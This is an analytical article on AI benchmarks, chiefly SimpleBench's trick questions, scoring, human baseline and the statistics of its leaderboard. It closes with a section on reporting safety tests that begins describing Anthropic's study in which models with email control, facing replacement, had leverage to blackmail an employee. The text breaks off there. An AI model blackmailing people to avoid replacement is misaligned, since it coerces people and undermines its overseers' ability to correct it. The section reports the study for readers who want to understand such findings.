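An error rate of 6.49% is more than twice the 2.6 points SmartGPT gained. It doesn't put a firm ceiling on scores, because a model can still happen to choose the listed answer to a bad question. But once the best models were within a few points of each other near 90%, the faulty questions could easily have determined their order. Philip found the problem by reading the questions the model got "wrong", which any analyst can do when a test is public. His own SimpleBench, partly a response to weak public tests, keeps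 most of its questions private, so outsiders can't check those this way.

### Are benchmarks losing their value?

By February 2026, Philip's doubts about benchmarks went beyond bad questions. In Signal to Noise's *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*, he wrote that 80% of the computation used to train frontier models now goes into post-training, when developers refine a general model against internal benchmarks in particular fields. Later that month he built an AI Explained episode around this idea, *Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Downfall of Benchmarks*.

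If a company can train specifically for coding or chess puzzles, a high score on them may mainly reflect that training and be of little use to a viewer who does other work. Machine-written summaries of the episode by Summify and Video Highlight agree on his main examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on coding and on ARC-AGI-2 but trailed on a broad test of professional work. He also cited the researcher Melanie Mitchell, who had found that changing how the ARC puzzles were encoded could change a model's accuracy. A model that understood the puzzle should do equally well whichever symbol stands for green.

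The evidence from other tests is mixed. Deveci and Ataman found that a model that improves on one benchmark usually improves on others of the same type, so a coding score is some evidence of general coding ability. They also found that scores often fall again on a new, harder test, which could be due to its difficulty or to contamination of the older tests. Philip still used scores himself, and announced a new SimpleBench record in the same episode.

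He also pointed viewers to the limits of a measure that many people treat as the best summary of progress. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. People often read the steeply rising charts of this figure as showing how many hours an AI can work alone. In a note of 22 January 2026, which Philip linked below the episode, METR said that this reading is wrong because the figure measures the person's time, and a model that succeeds is usually much faster.

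METR also warned that its estimates are imprecise. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Time horizons can also differ greatly between fields, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. A chart that shows the estimates without the intervals, or a headline about "five-hour AI", leaves out these caveats. The steep trend across many models is much better established than the time horizon of any one model.

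### Combining many tests

Averaging over many tests should help if they are flawed in different ways. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes an Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of scores on a fixed group of benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a statistical method from exam design that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. Epoch can therefore rate a model even if some of its scores are missing, which is useful when companies report different tests. In either index, contamination of one benchmark has a limited effect, and a company would have to target many tests to raise its model's position much.

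But a composite score depends on how it is built. In September, Astra topped Epoch AI's index, but on the Artificial Analysis index it trailed Fable 5.1 and was almost level with Sol. A single number also hides what people choosing a model most need to know. Astra can top Epoch's index without being the best choice for a programmer. And if developers train towards all the popular tests, averaging them won't remove the bias. An analyst does better to show a composite first and then the two or three benchmarks where the models differ most.

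Checking benchmark scores stays useful only if new benchmarks constantly replace old ones. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one staff member says that most benchmarks now saturate within months and the really good ones last a year or two. Another thinks benchmarks will still be important.

The usual alternative to benchmark scores is personal impressions, and Philip's February episode was subtitled "Welcome to the Vibe Era of AI". People who try a model for an afternoon are also running a test, with few questions, one effort setting, whatever harness the app uses, and no answer key. They usually can't answer any of the six questions at the top of this section about their own test. That is the best reason for the "No" in "So Benchmarks are fake? No", a chapter title in Philip's December 2025 episode on Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI could find out why Sol did badly on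 ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize had published its code, its scoring rule and records of the games. Nobody would have known where to look if the only evidence had been a few users saying that Sol seemed bad at games.

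## Building an independent test: how SimpleBench works

By September 2024, leading AI models were doing very well on university exams, and some people already considered them artificial general intelligence. In his Freethink essay that month, Philip argued that exams overstate a language model's ability because models easily memorise the textbooks that cover the material. He wanted questions about everyday situations that nobody had written up, where the average person would get most answers right and the best models would get most wrong.

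Most new benchmarks were becoming harder for people. Humanity's Last Exam has questions about translating an ancient Palmyrene inscription and about the tendons around a small bone in a hummingbird, according to a University of Sydney article (2026). Few viewers could tell whether a model had answered such questions correctly, or where it had gone wrong. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (2025), which introduces another test for non-experts, describes the same problem with expert benchmarks. Questions that viewers can answer themselves suit a video channel much better, since Philip can put one on the screen, let people pause, and then show them what the model did. SimpleBench also lets him score each release using questions and settings that the developer didn't choose.

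OpenAI published a similarly named test, SimpleQA, within days of the SimpleBench technical report. SimpleQA tests recall of facts, such as which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. In Signal to Noise's *OpenAI Fights ‘Simple’ with ‘Simple’ + Contradictory Leaks + Dev Day*, Philip guessed that people would score between 0 and 5% on it. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 42.7%. The same model scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, where the people Philip tested averaged 83.7%.

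### Vegetables on an upturned plate

In the essay's main example, a one-armed man named Stephen, a stickler for biological accuracy, puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a non-stick plate. He turns the plate upside down several times to look for marks on the other side, then counts the vegetables that remain on top, leaving out any fruit. The answer options are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The answer is zero, because everything fell off the first time he turned the plate. Stephen has only one arm, so he can't hold the food in place while he turns the plate, and nothing will stick to its non-stick surface. Philip also included irrelevant details about accuracy and fruit, which distract the model. Botanically a tomato is a fruit, so a model that takes this into account counts only the potato and the carrot and answers 2. Philip reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best models of the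 time, usually chose 2 or 1.

Many people had already seen chatbots miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". This happens because a model receives text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, so it doesn't see the separate letters. Philip called such questions a "cheap trick" and kept them out of his test. He also left out calculations such as 4^4^4, which people can't do in their heads either. In the plate question, by contrast, the model has all the information it needs and has to work out what happens to the food.

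Philip's explanation was that language models "model language, not reality". Words about fruit and accuracy lead the model into a familiar argument about tomatoes, and it can't simulate the plate turning over. Distractions have also reduced performance on other problems. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* cites 2024 work in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school-level maths problems, which cut o1-preview's performance by 17.5%.

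But a distracted model may still have some grasp of the physical world. Philip saw "faint flickers" of such a grasp, and thought that models might do noticeably better once they could check their own reasoning. By 2026 SimpleBench's website, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, listed Claude Fable within two points of the human average, so the weakness that the plate question exposed in the models of 2024 was probably not permanent.

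### The questions

An early version of the SimpleBench site was online when the essay appeared. On 31 October 2024 Philip's team launched a fuller version, with a leaderboard, code, ten sample questions and an eight-page technical report by Philip and a co-author named Hemang. The team wrote the questions by hand. Epoch AI counts 213 of them, and each has six answer options.

The questions fall into three groups, the first of which covers space and time. In the launch video, *ChatGPT with Search, Altman AMA*, Philip presented one about a juggler who throws a blue ball one metre into the air and a purple ball two metres. She then climbs a tall ladder, carefully balancing a balloon on her head, and solvers must say where the purple ball is now in relation to the blue one. Both are on the ground, because climbing a ladder takes far longer than a ball takes to fall, so the heights of the throws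 don't matter. Another example is in Weights & Biases' *simple_bench_competition_hard_set*, ten questions that the team later made public. Naomi lays her rucksack on the grass, passes a thin metal pole through both straps and fixes the pole immovably in the ground. The options for getting the rucksack off include turning it inside out and emptying it. The correct answer is "Yes, start by gripping it", presumably because she can slide it off the free end of the pole.

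The second group of questions requires social sense. In one, Sangita, a broke administrative assistant, is annoyed with Jeanine, who has backed out of sharing a car, insulted the previous boss's choice of office paint and neglected her Secret Santa duties "as CEO". The options include sacking Jeanine and privately telling her to get her act together. The right answer is that Sangita will pretend to like her and keep quiet, because Jeanine is the boss. The clue is the phrase "as CEO", near the end of the list of complaints.

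The team calls the third group "linguistic adversarial robustness", or trick questions. One alters an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the man's son, saying "he is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the SimpleBench version the mother dies instead, so a model that recognises the riddle and repeats the traditional answer will be wrong.

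In the essay, Philip wrote that he kept nearly all the questions private so that models couldn't memorise them. The ten samples have been public since the launch, and another ten since a competition in January 2025. If all 20 count towards Epoch AI's total, 193 remain private.

### Scoring a model

Philip's team puts the same short prompt in front of every question, and Epoch AI's page on SimpleBench reproduces it. The prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning who always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a mild hint. The team asks the model to think step by step and finish with a letter from A to F, which a program can mark without anyone interpreting the answer. The team removes the step-by-step request for OpenAI's o-series, which reasons before answering anyway.

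The team runs each question five times, usually at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word or part of a word. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely options, which at 0.95 are those that together make up 95% of the probability. With these settings, a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Testers can't set the temperature for the o-series.

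The score is the share of correct answers over all the runs:

score = correct answers ÷ (213 questions × 5 runs)

A model that gets a question right on three runs out of five earns three-fifths of a mark for it. Running 213 questions five times each gives 1,065 answers, so o1-preview's 41.7% would be about 444 correct. Repeating the questions reduces the effect of luck in a single run, but not the effect of which questions the team happened to write.

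The team also tested a few models with a prompt engineered for this benchmark. The prompt warned them that a question might be a trick, told them to allow for distractions and think about the real world, and added that a correct answer was critical to the user's career. The gains were slight, according to a late-2025 copy of the SimpleBench site, which marks these results with a footnote. Keeping them separate makes sense because the standard prompt is closer to normal use, in which people don't usually warn a chatbot about distractions.

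### The human sample

The first human figure was 92%. Philip gave the full set of questions to what he called a "handful" of people, and admitted they were more motivated and curious than average. He wrote in *Simple Bench*, an early page about the project, that English speakers, even "smart highschoolers", could score over 90%.

By the end of October he was using a lower figure, an average of 83.7% from nine participants. Some had only a high-school education, and the best scored 95.7%. The lower average is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on people Philip himself thought untypical. But nine is still very few. *Simple Bench Public*, the page that accompanies the ten sample questions, quotes the technical report's acknowledgement that a "small, self-funded team" couldn't recruit enough volunteers for a statistically robust average.

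Accounts differ on how much of the test the nine people took. Philip's newsletter refers to human performance on "the full Simple Bench", but Epoch AI's page says they answered some of the questions. The best participant's score isn't possible on a test of 213 questions, where 203 correct answers would give 95.3% and 204 would give 95.8%. That person must have answered a different number, though the benchmark may have been slightly smaller in 2024. If people saw only part of the test, that part would have to be about as hard as the rest for their average to be fairly compared with the models' scores.

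### The prompt competition

Many viewers told Philip that models such as o1 would get everything right if he changed the prompt. In the January 2025 AI Explained video *OpenAI Backtracks, Gunning for Superintelligence*, he invited them to prove it. His sponsor Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking AI experiments, offered a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses as first prize.

The competition used 20 questions, the ten samples and ten new ones. Under the rules in Weights & Biases' *Welcome, AI Explained fans!*, entrants could choose any model on an approved list, adjust settings such as the temperature, and rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a question. The prompt had to end with the usual answer format. Prizes would go to the first perfect scores, or to the highest scores by 31 January. Philip banned prompts that contained answers or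 hints about particular questions, such as telling the model to think about someone's legs. He wanted general advice that would work on any question. His own best prompts had scored 12 or 13, and he said he would be very impressed by 18.

The winner scored 18 out of 20 and third place scored 16, as Philip reported in February in *Claude 3.7 is More Significant than its Name Implies*. The winner's prompt included a warning to the model about a "weird British guy" with trick questions.

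This partly vindicated the viewers, since a few sentences of advice had produced five or six more correct answers than Philip's own attempts. But there are good reasons to discount the winning score. Philip said he had underestimated how much results vary from run to run, and that a prompt which scores 16 on one run might reach 18 once if someone reran it dozens of times. The arithmetic supports this, since a prompt that gives a model an 80% chance on every question will average 16 and reach 18 or more about one time in five. The true chance of reaching 18 is probably lower, because a model gets some questions right, or wrong, nearly every time. Even so, an entrant could gain a point or two by rerunning the same prompt. Entrants could also read all 20 questions while they refined their prompts, so a high score is weak evidence that the same prompt would work on the private ones.

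A general prompt can also reveal a lot without mentioning any particular question. The prompt in *o3-tests*, a public notebook from the sponsor's side, includes a warning that the answer "will not be the obvious one", advice to think about the location and physics of everything mentioned, and a note that the question may be an altered version of a riddle from the model's training. The model then has to rewrite the question and list the facts before it answers. This may be good advice, but SimpleBench is supposed to test whether a model notices for itself that something is odd. A model that succeeds only after such a warning can reason about a falling tomato, but doesn't do so unprompted.

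### Taking away the options

Philip also noticed from the competition that a model expecting a trick sometimes searches the options for the one that looks most like a trick answer, such as zero. A model could get the plate question right this way without thinking about the plate. He said he wanted to hide the options from models in a later competition.

A year later, in the February 2026 AI Explained episode on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Philip reported results from open-ended questions. Scores fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points without the answer options, according to Video Highlight's machine-written summary of the episode. The exact figures may be off, but a large drop fits what he had seen in the competition.

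Some of the fall comes from the loss of lucky guesses. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) estimates how much guessing can add by giving SimpleQA's questions six options each and calculating the score of a model that answers what it knows and guesses the rest. By the same calculation, a model that scores 80% on the multiple-choice version of SimpleBench would know the answers to 76% of the questions and guess the others, so losing the guesses would lower its score by only about four points. Most of a drop of 15 points or more must have another cause. The most likely cause is that the options themselves help the model, either by revealing the trick or by ruling out wrong ideas, though strict marking of free answers could also contribute.

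Other multiple-choice tests have the same problem. *It is time to move on from MCQs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that even small language models can score highly on them by using shortcuts in the options. It recommends answer matching, in which the tester asks the question without options and a second language model checks whether the reply means the same as a reference answer. This works only if the question is specific enough to have a single correct answer.

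The plate question passes that test because the only correct reply is "none". Sangita's question fails because a model asked what she will do might sensibly reply that she will look for another lift to work, which is not one of the listed options. The rucksack question would also need rewriting, because "start by gripping it" is only one of many ways to describe taking a bag off a pole. An open-ended SimpleBench is therefore a somewhat different benchmark with its own marking errors, and its scores don't belong on the same leaderboard as the multiple-choice scores.

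### Private questions, reviewers and volunteers

Anyone building a test like this has to decide how much of it to publish. Private questions are harder to train on, although the models' developers receive them on their servers whenever someone runs the test. Publishing the questions lets outsiders look for mistakes, as Philip did with MMLU.

One of the 20 public questions seems to have been published with the wrong answer. In the first version of the ten extra questions hosted by Weights & Biases, the listed answer to the altered surgeon riddle is A, "mother", although she has just died in the crash. The only sensible choice is C, "father", and the question is meant to catch this mistake. If the competition used this answer key, a model that reasoned perfectly would have scored 19 out of 20. One apparent error in 20 questions isn't enough to establish an error rate for the 193 private ones.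 A builder could let outsiders check more of a private test by publishing a batch of old questions each year and replacing them with new ones.

The choice of reviewers is just as important. Philip's early page says that he and PhDs from several fields vetted the questions. For questions about everyday life, getting a second opinion matters more than the reviewer having a PhD. For example, the question Philip used to announce the competition is about a man named Husain who is two football fields away from a laptop. A letter on the screen keeps changing at random. Husain can enlarge it by remote control, and he has trouble telling a "w" from an "m". How likely is he to guess the current letter? OpenAI's o1 Pro answered 96% because it focused on the "w" and the "m". The official answer is 1 in 26, on the grounds that he can't see the screen well enough to do better than chance.

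But a letter that filled a laptop screen would be about 20 centimetres tall. At 200 metres, a person with standard eyesight can read letters no smaller than about 29 centimetres, so someone with very sharp eyes might well recognise a few. The official answer is still far closer to the truth than 96%, but a reviewer who did this calculation would have asked Philip to place Husain further away in the question.

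Social questions are harder to check because their answers can't be calculated. The simplest safeguard is to have several people answer each question before anyone sees the official answer, and to drop any question they disagree on.

Some benchmark builders use AI models to filter questions. Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of Humanity's Last Exam* describes how that exam did this. Contributors submitted over 70,000 questions, and five of the best models of late 2024 tried each one. Only questions that all five got wrong went on to expert reviewers and a final panel, which left 2,500. This is a good way to find hard questions, but it guarantees that those five models start with very low scores.

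The same filter would be more troublesome in a test like SimpleBench, which compares models with people, because keeping only the questions that models failed would by itself widen the gap. Philip has said that his team didn't know in advance how the models would score, though Epoch AI notes that the questions were meant to be challenging for the models of the time. It would be cleaner to select questions only by whether people find them easy, and then report how models do on all of them.

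The last decision is how to divide the questions among the human volunteers. Nine people answering all 213 questions would give the builder 1,917 answers, but that is a lot of work for each unpaid volunteer. About 96 people answering 20 questions each would give about as many answers and show much more about how ordinary people vary. It is also easier to find 96 people with half an hour to spare than nine with several hours.

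Where the human participants come from also affects their average score. Fans of the channel know Philip's style of question and will look for the trick, which would raise the average. People paid by the question may rush, which would lower it and make the models look better by comparison. A test builder could address both problems by recruiting people who have never heard of the test and paying them a bonus for each correct answer.

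## What the SimpleBench scores show

In September 2024 the best score on SimpleBench was 27.5%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two years later it was 86.6%, by Claude Fable 5.1, and the human average of 83.7% was no longer out of reach. These are some of the models that led the benchmark along the way:

| Date | Model | Score | Chance-corrected score | Gap to human average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
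| September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.5% | 13.0% | −56.2 |
| October 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% | 30.0% | −42.0 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% | 54.9% | −21.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 71.7% | −7.3 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 75.5% | −4.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | 78.3% | −1.8 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 83.9% | +2.9 |

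The first four scores are in the table of 51 models on SimpleBench's site in November 2025. The newsletter writer Doroshenko recorded Fable 5 overtaking Gemini 3.1 Pro the following June, which ended a year of Google models in first place.

The share of wrong answers from the best model fell from 58.3% with o1-preview to 23.6% with Gemini 3 Pro and 13.4% with Fable 5.1, halving about once every ten to twelve months in both periods. Gains have slowed in points, from 35 in the first period to 10 in the second, but a model near the top has few questions left to gain.

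Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, well below the older GPT-4 Turbo at 25.1%, and GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, slightly below GPT-5 at 56.7%. The SimpleBench team guessed that OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o for maths and coding, and that this had weakened its more general reasoning.

SimpleBench lasted fairly long for a test with a human baseline. Models took 22 months from the launch of its full leaderboard to overtake non-expert people. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, they did so within a year, according to the essay *BYOB*.

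### The model that passed 83.7%

The best evidence that models have passed the human average on SimpleBench is a leaderboard snapshot from 8 September 2026, which the browser company Tabbit published. It lists Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, GPT-6 Astra at 83.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 82.4%. The standard GPT-6 Astra missed the human average by about one answer in 1,065.

Fable 5.1 was probably the first to pass. Anthropic released it on Tuesday 1 September, two days before OpenAI released Astra (The Cognitive Revolution, *AI:AM Highlights*, 2026). But the snapshot doesn't show when Philip's team tested each model, and Astra Pro scored only a tenth of a point lower.

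Tabbit labels its figures "unverified" because it couldn't recheck the original page, but they are probably right. Its score for Fable 5 matches the one on SimpleBench's own site and the one Doroshenko recorded. Edits to the site also fit Tabbit's figures. In a copy from 21 November 2026, the SimpleBench team has struck out "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", along with the claim that people outperform every model tested.

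Striking the words out is better than deleting them, because visitors can see what the team used to claim. Adding the date and the name of the model that prompted the change would be better still. Other descriptions stayed out of date for longer. On 25 September the podcast page still introduced Philip as the author of a benchmark that "reveals the remaining gap between LLM and human reasoning", although the same page described the day of the Astra launch as one when "benchmark-makers got humbled".

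### How much of the lead is luck

Philip's team wrote 213 questions out of the very many it could have written. Another 213 of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score for the same model. The usual formula for the margin at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

For Fable 5, which scored 81.9%, this comes to 5.2 points either way, so its score on an endless supply of such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 87%. The five runs per question do little to narrow this range. For these 213 questions alone, the only uncertainty comes from the model's answers varying between runs, which adds at most 2.3 points either way.

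The human average is at least as uncertain. According to Tabbit's page, the nine participants each answered 25 random questions and together covered the whole set. This probably explains why the best participant's 95.7% isn't a possible score on 213 questions. If the team split the questions among nine people, each would have had 23 or 24, and 22 right out of 23 is 95.7%. The human average would then come from about 213 answers, with a margin of about 5 points, like a model's. But people also differ in ability, and if their true scores typically varied by about seven points, which is a guess, the margin on an average of nine people would be about 8 points.

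Fable 5.1 leads the nine people by 2.9 points. Even with the smaller margin of error for the human average, a gap at least that large would occur about two times in five if the model and the people were equally good. So the data support the claim that the model is about level with the people tested, but not yet that it is better than people.

The same arithmetic makes the date of the crossing less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortfall of 4.1 points in February 2026 was also within the noise, and Gemini 3 Pro's 7.3 points in November 2025 was on the edge of it. The published scores show little more than that the best models drew level with this sample at some point in those ten months.

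The comparison with humans also depends on which people are chosen. The handful of keen volunteers in Philip's first trial averaged 92%, higher than any model's score in the September snapshot.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Some leaderboards account for these margins in their rankings. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% range lies entirely above its own. Under this rule, Fable 5.1 (82.0% to 91.2%) would share first place on SimpleBench with Gemini 3 Pro (70.7% to 82.1%), which is ten months older and scored ten points lower, because their ranges overlap, though by less than a tenth of a point.

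The rule is too cautious because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired test can compare them using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, either one is equally likely to have got each of those questions right.

Fable 5.1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is about 22 questions. If the models differed on 50 questions, with Fable 5.1 right on 36 and Gemini on 14, the lead would almost certainly be real, because 50 coin tosses would be that lopsided less than one time in 300.

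Fable 5 overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.3 points, or only about five questions. The result of a paired test would depend on how many questions one model got right and the other got wrong. If there were just five and Fable got them all right, chance would produce a gap that large one time in sixteen. If there were 25 and Fable got 15 of them right, it would do so about two times in five.

Outsiders can't run this test because the leaderboard gives only averages. The SimpleBench team could easily run it and publish the two counts for each pair of leading models without revealing any questions.

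### Guessing, and doing worse than guessing

Every question has six options, so random guessing should score one in six, or 16.7%. A chance-corrected score rescales the result so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect paper still counts as 100%:

chance-corrected score = (score − 1/6) ÷ (5/6)

Gemini 3.1 Pro's corrected score is (0.796 − 0.167) ÷ 0.833, or 75.5%. The correction keeps the models in the same order but widens every gap between them by a fifth. It changes the lowest scores most, reducing GPT-4o's from 17.8% to 1.4%.

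Some databases list corrected SimpleBench scores, which are easy to misread because the human average also needs correcting, to 80.4%. Comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's corrected 75.5% with the uncorrected human average makes the model look eight points behind when it was four. The same mistake makes Fable 5.1's lead almost disappear, as its corrected score is 83.9%.

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random, but GPT-4o mini did worse than random guessing. It scored 10.7%, or about 114 correct answers out of 1,065, when guessing would have produced about 178, and luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Some answers may have been marked wrong because the model didn't finish with a letter in the right format, but the more likely reason is that its reasoning led it to particular wrong options. A model that adds up the vegetables on Philip's upturned plate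 will choose 2 or 3, whereas a random guess would be 0, the correct answer, one time in six.

GPT-4o mini's corrected score is therefore about −7%. A negative score makes no sense as a measure of knowledge, but it can be a sign that the model understood the questions well enough to fall for their traps. So the low scores of 2024 don't necessarily show a lack of knowledge, because a model can fall for a trap even when it knows the fact that would have helped it answer correctly.

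### Language or reality

In 2024, Philip wrote that language models "model language, not reality" to explain why they failed. The early SimpleBench site, which he put up that September, described the benchmark as "an encapsulation of the reasoning deficit found in AI like ChatGPT". If he meant that such models could never deal with situations like the plate, he was wrong, or at least SimpleBench no longer supports the claim. The models that score above 80% are still language models, and they take the same text-only test.

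But he qualified this by predicting that models might improve once they could check their own reasoning. o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, supported that prediction by beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 14 points. The more modest claim that the models of 2024 relied too much on familiar wording fits both the low scores then and the high scores now.

It is unclear why the scores rose. Models may have become better at reasoning about everyday situations, or developers may have trained them on similar trick questions. Or the test may always have measured resistance to distraction, in which case the models already had much of the knowledge they needed in 2024 and have since learned to ignore irrelevant details.

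**Better reasoning.** In the November 2025 table, DeepSeek's V3 scored 18.9%, and R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 to reason at length, scored 30.9%. But reasoning at length doesn't guarantee a high score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 1.5 points from its thinking mode, and OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, scored 18.1% and 22.8%. GPT-4.5, a very large model that didn't reason before answering, beat both with 34.5%. Claude 4 Opus scored 58.8%, some 13 points above the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet.

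Model size seems to help a good deal on SimpleBench, as one would expect if the questions draw on broad knowledge of how objects and people behave. A small model trained heavily on maths would lack that knowledge. But a large model can also memorise more, so the effect of size alone doesn't show that the questions draw on such knowledge.

Twenty of SimpleBench's questions are public, and a developer could have a model write thousands of similar ones to train on. One of the original samples on the benchmark's public page describes Beth putting ice cubes in a frying pan over several minutes. From the numbers given, one can calculate that she adds 11 cubes in the third minute, but the question asks how many whole cubes are left in the pan. The answer is none, because the hot pan melts them. Like the plate question, it includes a calculation that a physical fact makes irrelevant.

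Memorising the public questions themselves can't explain the 59-point rise. If all 20 count towards the score, they make up about 9% of the test, and a model that would have got 80% of them right anyway gains only four questions, or 1.9 points, by memorising them. That still matters when the lead over people is 2.9 points, so it would help if the team reported scores on the private questions separately.

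Practice on the same type of question could have a much larger effect. There is no direct evidence that any developer did this for SimpleBench, but something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder pointed out that Claude Opus 5, which set a record on that benchmark, was developed after the format of its games became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Fable 5, and improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of puzzle, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

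Scores dropped when Philip hid the answer options, which also suggests that the leading models' performance depended partly on seeing a list that included the trick answer.

A direct check of SimpleBench would be to give models and people, in the same week, new questions by writers who have never seen the old ones. To check for memorised questions, Philip's team could also give a model the first half of a private question and see whether it supplies the rest. *BYOB* describes a similar test, in which OpenAI found that three leading models, given only a coding task's identifier and a brief hint, could each reproduce the original fix, down to the variable names.

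GPT-4o mini's score is the best evidence that SimpleBench measures resistance to distraction, because irrelevant details can mislead a model only if it takes them in. A tester could measure the effect by writing a plain version of each question. The plain version of the plate question would leave out the fruit, the arm and the stickler for accuracy, and ask what happens to a tomato on a non-stick plate when somebody turns the plate over. If the old models answered the plain versions correctly and failed the originals, SimpleBench was mostly a test of attention. Their failures would still matter to users, whose own questions are full of irrelevant details, but they would be much weaker evidence about whether a model has any grasp of reality.

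Real improvement probably explains most of the gains on SimpleBench. By September 2026, models from three competing companies had scored above 82%, and larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. In the same week, Astra was playing games it had to work out for itself. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how one of these games works, it generally needs about as many moves as people do. A model that had only learned how trick questions are worded would be unlikely to manage that. But familiarity with trick questions could easily add three points to a SimpleBench score, and that is the whole gap between Fable 5.1 and the nine people.

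### Humanity's First Exam

If models had only learned to spot Philip's kind of trick, they should still struggle with other simple tasks. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind published a test of this, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). It has 544 short prompts on tasks such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following an instruction exactly. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

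The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The team runs every prompt repeatedly, then reports how often a model gets a prompt right on a single try and, much more strictly, how often it succeeds consistently across the repeated tries and the variants. The best five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, so they made a mistake somewhere in about one family in seven. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the best on the strict measure, with 92.4%. Among weaker models, the difference between solving a task at least once and solving it reliably was as large as 80 points.

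SimpleBench's average can't distinguish consistent models from inconsistent ones. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly scores 80% on average, and so does a model that always gets the same 80% of the questions right. The first would get only about a third of the questions right on all five runs, and would be far more annoying to use. The team already has five answers to each question, so it could report the share that a model gets right every time.

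The two tests also differ in what they cover. SimpleBench is all text, while 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam were in visual perception. More time to reason helped models much less with visual perception than with text. Only four of the exam's 136 families are about common sense and physical reasoning, the area closest to the plate and the ice cubes, and two more are about cause and effect. The remaining weakness in easy tasks therefore seems to be mostly visual, and a high SimpleBench score is poor evidence of how well a model handles images.

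Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media and wrote new prompts that had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail each original prompt at least once in four tries. This filter is much looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which kept only questions that all or nearly all of the tested models got wrong, and that helps explain the high single-try scores. The results still overstate how often models fail at ordinary tasks, because the questions target known weaknesses.

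The low strict scores may not last either. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, frontier models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Google has asked the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong, with a deadline of 15 December. Adding these questions will keep the exam useful for finding weaknesses but make scores from different editions hard to compare. By contrast, SimpleBench's questions have changed so little that scores from 2024 and 2026 can be compared, but the best models now get only about 29 of the 213 wrong, and the answer key may be wrong for some of those.

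## Reporting safety findings from system cards and papers

In a safety test, the testers usually put a model into a situation they have invented and record what it does. The result means little without the situation, which is also the first thing a short retelling leaves out. Someone who reports a safety finding faithfully tells the audience:

- what situation the testers built, and which ways out of it they closed
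- what they told the model, including anything untrue
- how often the behaviour occurred, and in how many trials
- whether anyone has seen it in real use
- what the developer concluded
- what people outside the company think of the test and of that conclusion

An analyst can usually find the first five in the developer's documents on launch day. Outside opinion takes longer, so early coverage should at least say that the evidence so far comes only from the developer.

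### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful actions that a model chooses in order to reach its goals. The testers gave each model control of email at a fictional company, so it could read the company's messages and send its own without anyone's approval. Log AI reported in a newsletter item, *AI tools might blackmail when threatened*, that the study tested 16 models.

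Philip explained the study in the AI Explained episode *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?*, published on 24 June. In the version he described most fully, the testers gave a Claude Sonnet model the goal of serving American interests. The model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it with a model that had a more global focus, and that an employee named Kyle was behind the change. Other emails hinted that Kyle was having an affair with a colleague. The chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach for ten hours, so the model couldn't appeal to them. The testers also falsely told the model that nobody would see its written reasoning.

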